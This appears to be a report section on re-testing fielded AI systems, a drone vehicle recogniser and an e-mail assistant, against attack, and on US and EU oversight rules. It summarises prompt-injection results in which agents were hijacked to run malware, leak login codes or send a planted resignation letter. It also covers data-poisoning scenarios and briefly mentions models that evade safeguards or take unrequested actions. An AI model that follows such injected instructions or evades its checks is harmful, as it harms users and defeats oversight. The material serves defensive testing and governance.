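Testers don't always stay within their limits, and AI tools may make this worse. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 penetration testers who could use a language model with 20 matched testers who could not. Fifteen testers with the model tried at least once to exceed the limits of the test, compared with 2 without it. The group with the model made 505 such attempts, and the other group made 8. A few people accounted for much of the total, but after the researchers excluded four participants and their matched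 counterparts, 11 of 16 testers with the model had still made an attempt, compared with 2 of 16 without it. The testers with the model also found more flaws, so banning such tools would probably mean finding fewer. Enforcing the limits with network blocks and restricted accounts is safer than relying on written instructions.

Tests on physical systems need further safeguards. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends emergency stop buttons and interlocks for testers who inject faults, and notes that an automatic fallback makes it safer to try more aggressive attacks. For System A, testers could put deceptive patterns on their own vehicles at a test range and keep the results away from anyone who might act on them.

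A real attack may occur during the test. The control group should give every injected item an identifier that the group can look up within minutes but the monitor and the analysts can't see. If an alarm doesn't match any injected item, the group stops the test and the staff continue responding to it as a real attack. Analysts should treat every alarm as genuine until they are told otherwise, since an attacker who learned the test schedule could choose to strike during the test.

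## When should a fielded system be attacked and tested again?

A programme should attack and test a fielded system again on set dates, after the system changes, when a new threat appears, and when a monitor raises an alarm. It needs all four triggers because any one alone would leave some weaknesses undiscovered for months. It also has to choose which tests to repeat, since repeating everything after every change would be too expensive and repeating only the old attacks would reveal little about new ones.

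### The four retest triggers

The table applies the triggers to System B, the office assistant.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A full attack test every January and July | Anything that goes wrong between tests |
| Change to the system | An administrator connects the payment system | Changes that nobody declares; new attacks on an unchanged system |
| New threat | Researchers publish a flaw in a similar assistant | Attacks that nobody has published; changes to System B itself |
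| Alarm | The assistant starts sending far more messages than usual | Attacks that the monitor doesn't detect |

Testing on fixed dates doesn't require anyone to notice anything first, but new weaknesses go untested until the next date. If a weakness appears at a random time, that delay averages six months with annual tests and about six weeks with quarterly tests.

A change trigger depends on a list of what counts as a change. For System B, the list should include the model, standing instructions, tools, permissions, filter and document sources. If several agents work together, adding one should count as a change to the whole group. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe output 43% of the time.

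To learn of new threats, someone has to read security news, suppliers' notices and catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, and the programme needs a rule for deciding what is relevant. For example, System B's operator might retest within a week of any report of a successful attack on an assistant that reads outside e-mail. The release of a stronger AI model can also be a new threat, since Kurakin and colleagues found that their targets became less resistant as the attacking models improved.

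An alarm should lead to a retest even if the cause is harmless, because the system may now be working under conditions that nobody tested. Richard and colleagues describe proposals to reopen a system's approval whenever its measured behaviour changes enough, an idea from aviation and nuclear power. They call the question of how large that change must be a primary unresolved issue. If a programme checks behaviour daily and the measurement crosses the threshold by chance on 1% of days, the programme will order three or four needless retests a year. A higher threshold would avoid these but might miss a real change.

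### Which old results survive a change

Richard and colleagues suggest written rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after an update. A workable rule is that a result remains valid if the update changes nothing the result depended on. Testers can apply this rule only if they recorded what each result depended on. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want every report of a successful attack to state the attacker's capability, the behaviour it caused, the objective it affected, and how often and under what conditions it worked.

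Suppose System B's operator has four earlier results and is considering two different changes.

| Earlier result | After connecting a payment system | After replacing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't log in to the server | Check only the new connection | Still valid |
| Planted instructions succeed in 2% of attempts | Rerun a sample, since the new tool's description becomes part of the model's input | No longer valid |
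| A successful injection does little harm | No longer valid, since the assistant can now move money | Still valid if the permissions are the same |
| The monitor catches 90% of attacks | Add attacks that misuse payments | Measure normal behaviour again, then retest |

Rerunning a sample of the old attacks takes little effort but reliably detects only large changes in the success rate. If the testers rerun 100 attacks and the rate is still 2%, they should see about two successes. They would see six or more only about 1.5% of the time, so six successes would justify a full retest. But if the rate had doubled to 4%, they would still see fewer than six about four times out of five.

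A programme can approve some frequent changes in advance, within limits. System A, the drone's vehicle recogniser, gets a new model every month. The programme could let each one enter service if it has the same design, was trained on data from the same checked sources, and passes tests on a fixed set of reference photographs and known attacks. A new camera or a new region would fall outside the limits and require a wider test. The developers should compare each model with the one that passed the last full test as well as with last month's, or small losses in performance could add up unnoticed.

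### Finding changes that nobody declared

Some changes reach no list, such as the daily growth of System B's memory. Richard and colleagues suggest periodically running a frozen copy of the approved system on a sample of live inputs, so the copy that helps investigators after an incident can also reveal such changes. For System B, this would work as follows:

1. When the assistant passes its test, the operator saves the model, settings, standing instructions, list of tools and starting memory.
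2. Each week, a program draws 500 requests at random from live traffic and gives them to the frozen copy. The copy receives recorded replies from the tools, so it can't send real messages.
3. The program compares the copy's actions with what the live assistant did.
4. It also runs the copy a second time on the same requests, to measure how often the copy disagrees with itself.

Suppose two runs of the copy choose different actions for 30 of the 500 requests, or 6%, through ordinary variation. If the live assistant differs from the copy on 55 requests, or 11%, the gap between the two rates is nearly three times its standard error and probably not due to chance. Staff can then read the 55 cases. A person has to judge them because some of the differences may be improvements, such as the assistant remembering which colleague handles invoices.

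For System A, a frozen copy can also reveal missed vehicles, which the analysts' corrections often leave out. The developers could run the approved model and the current one on 10,000 recent images and send analysts only the images on which the two disagree. If the models disagree on 200 images, and in 50 the approved model found a vehicle that the current one missed, the developers would look at what those 50 have in common. If 40 show the same type of truck, someone may have poisoned the retraining data.

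The comparison shows only whether the system has changed, so it can miss an attack. A planted message that deceives both copies produces no difference between them, and neither does a backdoor that was already there when the system passed its test. The operator also can't freeze an outside supplier's model, so if the supplier updates it without notice, both copies change together. The operator can partly solve this by saving the original answers to a fixed set of requests and sending the same requests again every week.

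Each approved change also makes a frozen copy less like the live system, so the operator needs a new copy after each full retest. The old copy is still worth keeping as a fixed reference for spotting slow deterioration.

### Known attacks and new ones

Rerunning known attacks shows whether an old flaw has returned and allows a fair comparison between versions. It reveals little about how well the current version would resist a new attack designed for it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the difference between known and new attacks with the help of the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

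The tests used AgentDojo, a public collection by ETH Zurich researchers of simulated offices, banks, travel services and chat channels. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The October 2024 version of the model resisted the collection's existing attacks much better than the version before it.

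The red team then wrote new attacks for that model. It developed them on a random selection of user tasks in the simulated office and tested them on tasks it had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular office or bank.

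An operator who had only rerun the old attacks would have concluded that the new model was fairly safe. Reruns suit frequent checks after small changes, but a major change or a new threat calls for a search for new attacks. Testers should then add any new attack that succeeds to the known set. The experiment used a model from 2024, so the 81% doesn't indicate how current models would perform, but the gap is a good reason to distrust a low score on old attacks.

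CAISI also found that an average over several goals can mislead. It looked at five attacker's tasks:

- sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger the user's login code
- writing a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was meeting that day
- stealing and deleting the user's five largest files, then demanding a ransom

The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely by task. The malicious program was both likely to succeed and very harmful. Large-scale file theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argued that its consequences were serious enough to require protection anyway.

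### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
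|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

For System B, another attempt may cost the attacker only another e-mail. A test that tries each attack once would therefore understate the risk.

When CAISI repeated each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula predicts nearly 100%, because 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would all fail less than once in a billion series. But the tasks were not equally easy, and repeated attempts could still fail on some of them. For example, the average would be exactly 80% if an attack eventually worked on four tasks and never on the fifth.

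Applying the formula to an average can overstate the risk. Suppose half of an organisation's assistants obey a certain message 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts. But after 100 attempts on each assistant, the attacker has succeeded against only about 43% of them. The formula can also overstate the risk when the attacker sends exact copies of one message, because they may fail for the same reason every time.

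Attempts can also affect each other in ways that help the attacker. A person who studies each refusal and improves the message is more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first. But a defender who blocks senders after ten suspicious messages makes later attempts harder. Testers should therefore report the results for 1, 10 and 100 real attempts on each goal, and state whether the attacker could learn between attempts and whether the defender could respond.

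### Contests, bounties and automated attackers

CAISI's next large set of results came from a public contest run by the company Gray Swan, which invited people to hijack agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

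If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding against the first model and 8 against the second. The participants made an average of nearly 600 attempts each and could learn from their failures, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The difference between models is still large enough to matter when an operator chooses one.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models weren't consistently more secure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but attacks on the less robust models seldom transferred to the more robust ones. Operators building a set of known attacks should therefore collect those that defeated the more robust models. These are hard to get, because the organisers published only 95 attacks, all against the open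 model Qwen, and none of them worked on a closed model. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to CAISI and the British institute.

The organisers planned to repeat the contest every quarter to keep the results current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injections against agents as companies actually deploy them, which Reflection is sponsoring with other developers.

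Bounties bring in attackers with more varied ideas than a small internal team. But an ordinary bounty rewards only successful attacks, so the operator doesn't learn how many people tried and failed. A contest that records every attempt would show this. Neither would suit System A, a military drone that its operator can't let the public study.

Developers also run automated attackers against their own products. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attack programs that run continuously against past, current and future versions of the model. Including old versions helps separate improvements in the model from changes in the attacks.

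OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. The attacker writes a malicious page or message, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. In one example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted e-mail made the agent send the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI used the attacks it found to train a more resistant agent, though it doubted that anyone would ever solve prompt injection completely.

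An automated attacker can repeat its search after every update, and a developer can give it access to the system's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. But it may keep finding variations on attacks it has already found. People who haven't seen its results can look for other kinds of attack.

### SABER, a test of military vehicles

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is trying to develop this kind of repeated attack testing for vehicles. It aims to build a model red team that keeps adding new methods and to write procedures that other military testers can use. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA promised exercises that would be "more than just one-off verifications". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier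 work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

The red team combines physical objects such as printed patterns, attacks on the AI itself, computer intrusion, and electronic warfare, which interferes with sensors and signals. Its attacks must take effect through the AI, so it may break into a database to poison training data, but it may not simply take over a vehicle's steering. The targets are systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, excluding generative AI.

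Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out a 24-month schedule.

| Stage | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 4 months | Planning the exercises |
| Exercise 1 | 9 months | Attacks on a self-driving ground vehicle, to reduce its average speed |
| Exercise 2 | 9 months | Attacks on a helicopter-style drone, to make its reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
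| Conclusion | 2 months | Writing up the methods and lessons |

Each exercise has four experiments of at least seven days each, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. According to DARPA's call for proposals (2025), the ground vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, laser range-finding and radar, while the drone will probably have only the two kinds of camera. The exercises include a working retraining process, so the red team can try to poison it.

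The call for proposals bars giving the red team passwords, ready-made backdoors or copies of the model before an attack. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Gray-box means partial knowledge of the system, and hidden-box apparently means even less access than black-box. The comparison could help answer the National Academies committee's question about how much attacks depend on access that a real opponent wouldn't have.

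Bastian's measure of the red team's effectiveness is:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ_cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both on a common scale. The three weights, θ, reflect the importance of each factor and add up to 1. A red team gets a higher R by doing more damage, working faster or spending less.

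Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. In the first experiment, an attack slows the ground vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.6, and T and C are both 0.8. R is then 1 / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 1.43. If a later attack cuts the speed to 8 kilometres an hour and T to 0.6, R rises to about 1.82, an improvement of 27%. DARPA's targets are to improve on the baseline by 10%, 20% and 40% in the second, third and fourth experiments.

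The formula is less clear for the drone. Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as its performance under attack, but a more damaging attack would then lower R, so the formula makes sense only with the success rate. In either exercise, a higher R may mean that the attackers have improved while the vehicle has stayed the same. DARPA will share its findings with the developers, but the programme does not include improving the vehicles' defences.

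DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but the known contracts came later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a Lockheed Martin contract from the same month worth up to $4.7 million. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company developing the physical attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract.

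If the 24 months began in February, the third experiment on the ground vehicle was due around the end of November 2026. DARPA had apparently published no results by early December. It may never publish many, because participants in the exercises need a secret clearance and the agency must approve any publication. For now, System A's planners can use only the design of SABER, the closest public programme to a test of their system.

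### What repeated attacks cost, and what they can't show

Automated reruns are usually much cheaper than a new search by people. Suppose System B's operator has 200 known attacks, tries each one 25 times and pays 10 cents a run. A full rerun costs $500, so 30 reruns a year, one after each change, cost $15,000. Hiring four human attackers for ten working days at $1,500 a day each costs $60,000. The operator might therefore run the known attacks after every change but hire the team only twice a year, after a major change or in response to a serious new threat.

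For System A, running known attack images through each monthly model is also cheap, but flying over treated vehicles takes a test range, aircraft, crews and suitable weather. A yearly field test, with extra ones after a change of camera or region, may be all the programme can afford. The image tests should help the programme choose which patterns to test in the field, since a pattern that has no effect in recorded images is less likely to be worth a day at the range.

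Red teaming can find flaws but can't show their absence. A team that finds nothing may have lacked time, skill or imagination, and attackers will have other ideas later. The result is still informative if the team reports its access, its tools and the hours it spent. An operator learns more from "no success in 400 hours by four experienced people" than from "no flaws found". If later teams get the same time and up-to-date tools, the operator can also see whether attacks are becoming harder.

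Two teams that work separately can provide a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one finds 12 flaws in System B and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, which leaves about 4. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, and there may be some that neither team's methods can find.

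Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming is only for show unless the organisation records each problem, ranks it by risk, fixes what it decides to fix and checks that the repair has caused no new fault. They also think it focuses too much on models and too little on the people and systems around them. If System B's operator still hasn't repaired July's flaws by January, another attack test will mostly find them again, and the money would be better spent on the repairs.

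## What do official rules require, and are they carried out?

US military rules require programmes to plan for monitoring and retesting after fielding, and to test AI systems against poisoning, evasion and other attacks. The main rule excludes generative AI, although the Pentagon's portal for such tools had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). European law sets similar requirements for high-risk civil systems but exempts military ones. There is little public evidence of how well military programmes comply, and the Pentagon has cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

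### What Manual 5000.101 requires

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, issued by the Department of Defense in December 2024, covers operational testing and live-fire testing. Live-fire testing began as shooting at vehicles and ships to see whether they survived, and now includes cyberattacks and attacks on AI. Six of the manual's requirements directly concern attacks after fielding.

| Subject | Requirement | What the programme must decide for itself |
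|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The test strategy must include a plan to identify and address changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing | What to measure, how often, and who responds |
| Retest triggers | The programme manager must write criteria that will trigger testing and reporting after fielding | The criteria |
| Measures to check again | The test strategy must include the measures of effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality that need re-evaluation in service, as the system and the threat change | The schedule and the pass marks |
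| Attacks | Live-fire testing must include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction | The number and strength of attacks, and the attacker's access |
| Stopping or going back | Test organisations must support monitoring and governance of the fielded system, "such as" automatic alerts, disengagement, and a return to an earlier version or safer mode | Which of these the system will have |
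| Access | The programme manager must ensure that testers can use the training data and the model's technical specifications | What to do if a supplier refuses |

The rules list disengaging and reverting only as examples, so a programme could arguably comply without being able to restore an old model. The monitoring clause mentions changes to the design or environment, but not attacks. A planner who read only that clause might watch for new sensors and early snow but not for an opponent. The clause on repeat checks refers to a "rapidly changing threat environment", so it helps to read the two together.

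The manual also requires attacks on the whole system but makes attacks on the model by itself optional. That priority is sensible because a deceived model does harm only through the system around it. However, the manual defines "extraction" and "interrogation" in unusual ways, so a programme could mark both as done without trying to copy a model by using its answers. A test plan should therefore describe each attack in a sentence instead of relying on its name.

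The manual is meant for systems that learn from labelled examples, such as System A, the drone's vehicle recogniser. System A's test plan would have to state when, how and how often the developers retrain the model, and which regression tests follow. Its testers would also need a set of test images that has nothing in common with the training data and that the developers never see. Under the manual, this set should include unfamiliar conditions and grow over time.

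What testers can access depends largely on the contract. The manual directs test organisations to help programme managers write contracts that give testers the developer's computing environment, training and validation data, training methods, and the model with its parameters. A programme that leaves these out of the contract may have to pay for them later or do without. For example, testers can rerun old versions of System A's recogniser to find out when a fault began only if the contract gives the government those versions.

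### Exclusions, amendments and advice

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department promised to update it when test procedures for these matured. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of manuals, still showed the original date and no amendment in a version that included other changes up to 10 July 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no newer policy on AI testing up to April. The department did issue a related rule, *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), which covers cyber testing during development and took effect in February.

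If a military office used System B, the e-mail assistant, Manual 5000.101 would not require anyone to write retest triggers for it or to test it with malicious e-mails. Other software and cybersecurity rules would still apply, and tools excluded from this manual may still be tested. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work only after months of security testing. That approval doesn't show what will happen after the next change to the model.

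Guidebooks fill some of the gaps, though programme managers are not required to follow them. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre on cybersecurity, explained in webinar slides that instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks show practitioners how to do it. The Department of Defense issued two such guidebooks in 2025, one in February on AI-enabled systems and one in September on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). Both deal with developmental testing, but their advice on fallbacks and fault injection is also useful after fielding.

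The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, also publishes advice, including a Responsible AI toolkit. This advice has somewhat more force because, under Manual 5000.101, testers are to fit their work into the life cycle that the toolkit describes. Besides security, the toolkit covers matters such as fairness and traceability.

### Civil rules in Europe

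The European Union's AI Act puts its duties mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The three relevant articles concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, or that act as safety components in regulated products.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to remain suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, their protections must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve the poisoning of data or ready-made components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning in service, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs.

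The list resembles the one in Manual 5000.101, but the Act requires adequate protection, while the manual requires testing. A provider whose system passed every test could still breach the Act if its protections were inadequate. A US programme could comply with the testing rule by carrying out all four kinds of attack and recording the results, even if three of the attacks succeeded. Neither text sets a maximum attack success rate.

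Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

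An attack that fails, goes unnoticed or causes no serious harm produces no report under Article 73, so planners can't use the reports to estimate how often attacks occur.

The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its rules on most high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A provider should check the amended text for the date that applies to its product.

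The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them, so System A is exempt. If the same recogniser also counted lorries for a civilian border agency, the exemption would not cover that use. System B is a civil product, but it probably isn't high-risk if it only summarises mail and books meetings. It probably would be high-risk if its owner also used it to rank job applicants.

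### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators, like military testers, face the problem that an AI product may need frequent updates and a full review of each one would take too long. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one.

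Advance approval of System A's monthly retraining would work the same way. The weak point is the choice of tests, because an attacker may be able to do damage within the plan's limits. Suppose a plan lets a company retrain a program that reads chest X-rays if the new version still detects disease in at least 92% of a test set of 1,000 images of diseased lungs. The old version detects 940, including 19 of the 20 that show a rare disease. If poisoned data make the new version miss all 20 but change nothing else, it detects 921, or 92.1%, and the company can release it.

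A separate minimum for each disease would catch this fault. It would need more than 20 test images to measure a small decline, but 20 are enough to show that detection has collapsed.

### Fewer people to oversee testing

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation issued Manual 5000.101. The armed services' own test organisations carry out the tests. The director's office reviews test plans and reports for programmes on its oversight list, and must approve any exceptions to the manual for those programmes. The office is the main independent check on whether a service follows the rule.

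In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff. The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) argued that redundant and non-essential work was hampering rapid deployment of the best systems. DefenseScoop reported that the office then had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, and that the memo allowed it 30 civilians and 15 military staff.

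The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published the most detailed figures. The authorised civilian posts in its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up as follows.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts in the cyber assessment programme | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office has thus regained some of the lost posts, including nearly all of those in the cyber programme, which is probably the most relevant to attacks on AI. Some of these authorised posts may be vacant. A critical letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the same GAO audit for a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, but doesn't explain the larger starting figure.

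The office also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The list works out to about 3.0 programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026. By this measure the workload grew by about a quarter, but the true increase is probably larger. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the reorganisation also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the department's raw test data. Staff had no access to the central data store for about two months, and some took on programmes in fields they didn't know.

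GAO concluded that the staff cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not trace any specific failure to the cuts. These figures also do not show how many of the 92 programmes that left the list used AI. The manual still applies to those that did use AI, but the independent office no longer reviews their test plans.

Outsiders have also lost a way to check whether systems are tested. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Terrill (2026), *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, and the letter from Senator Warren's office. A public report would seldom describe an attack on System A in detail, for good reasons, but it could show whether anyone had tested the system at all.

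### What GAO found about AI oversight

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covered the CDAO's Responsible AI work. The CDAO had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* adds that officials thought the true number was probably higher. If the department doesn't have a full list of its AI systems, it can't be sure that each one has a monitoring plan.

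GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Four said none of their system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles.

Ten systems are too few to represent 378, and GAO warned against generalising from them. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so practice may have changed since. The seven positive answers are only weak evidence of protection against attack, because continuous monitoring might mean a check for drift that a careful attacker could evade. The three respondents who didn't know are more informative, because under Manual 5000.101 the test strategy for any system it covers should already have answered the question.

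The offices meant to help also had problems. The CDAO's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained unfinished. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department told GAO that it could have helped with difficulties they had during that time. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council still had no charter when GAO published its findings.

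Two of the difficulties that Bot Mutiny describes affect security testing directly. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where a programme like System A would need them. The Air Force said that it lacked transparency into the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. Under Manual 5000.101, programmes are supposed to obtain that information by contract, so either some contracts fail to do this or the manual doesn't cover these models.

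The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to deal with the staff shortage. As of late October, GAO still listed both as open.

### Reporting duties for suppliers

Much of the AI the Pentagon now uses comes from a few large companies. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on classified networks. A weakness in one of these models could affect many offices at once, and the supplier will often learn of it first.

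A Senate bill from October 2026 would make suppliers share that knowledge. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the proposal by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report who has access to their models' parameters, any sabotage or theft, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unrequested actions. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. The defence secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules.

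The bill's deadlines are shorter than Europe's general 15-day limit but longer than its two-day limit for widespread infringements and disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill also covers some flaws that have not yet caused harm.

| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for some types |
| Senate bill | A national security incident, such as theft of a model's parameters | 72 hours after discovery |
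| Senate bill | A material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model | 7 days after the company finds the issue to be material |

The last deadline leaves the company much discretion, because the seven days begin only when it decides that the flaw is material. Cline, the maker of the programming assistant, left a reported flaw in place for 39 days. A supplier that was equally slow to assess a report could let weeks pass before the seven days began. Counting from the first credible report would avoid this, but it would also lead to more reports about flaws that turn out to be trivial.

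The bill would help an operator who waits for news of a threat before testing again. It wouldn't replace the operator's own tests, because a supplier can't know which tools and permissions an office has given the model.

### Faster fielding or more testing

In January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy that called for an "AI first" force. It directed the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release and set up a board to remove barriers. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. Manual 5000.101 is a departmental rule, so the board could presumably waive the parts of it that go beyond the law. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the demand for deployment within a month. It also listed assurance, meaning confidence that AI is reliable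 and controllable, as one of its four aims, but it did not make any office responsible for assurance or direct funding to it.

One of the strategy's leading projects, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for battle management and decision support. If those agents run on language models, as most agents now do, the manual does not cover them. The department had planned to first demonstrate its leading projects by July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' progress.

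There is a good case for speed. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the lack of evaluation, still think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, and that military advantage depends on how widely a force uses a technology. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that test safety rules should reflect the different risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew. Slow testing can also leave a system in service with a known weakness, and System A shows how serious the consequences might be.

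Suppose that 990 ordinary vehicles and 10 vehicles with a deceptive pattern come into view each day. The current model finds only 5% of the patterned vehicles and a repaired model would find 80%, so each day spent testing the repair means 7.5 fewer detections. But the repair may have a hidden fault that makes it miss another 5% of ordinary vehicles, about 50 a day, and without a test the staff might take ten days to notice. Skipping the test would then lose about 500 detections. If the test is sure to find the fault, it is worthwhile when the probability of the fault is higher than the figure in the table.

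| Length of test | Treated vehicles missed meanwhile | Break-even if all vehicles matter equally | Break-even if a treated vehicle matters 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 15 | 3% | 60% |
| 30 days | 225 | 45% | Never worthwhile |

Few programmes would accept a 3% risk of a fault that serious without a two-day check. Waiting a month is much harder to justify when an opponent is already exploiting the old model, especially if the treated vehicles are missile launchers. A delay is easier to justify for a new system that replaces nothing, because the troops already have some way of working without it and waiting doesn't leave a known flaw in use. It is also easier to justify if a fault could kill people rather than lower a detection rate.

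Speed is also part of the case for more testing. Kane and Chaudhry argue that soldiers will bypass a system if nobody has found out how it fails, so a rushed release may not lead to wider use. An earlier GAO report from December 2025 criticised the department's test policies for failing to involve testers early in most large programmes. Involving them early can save time later, for example by ensuring that the contract includes access to the model.

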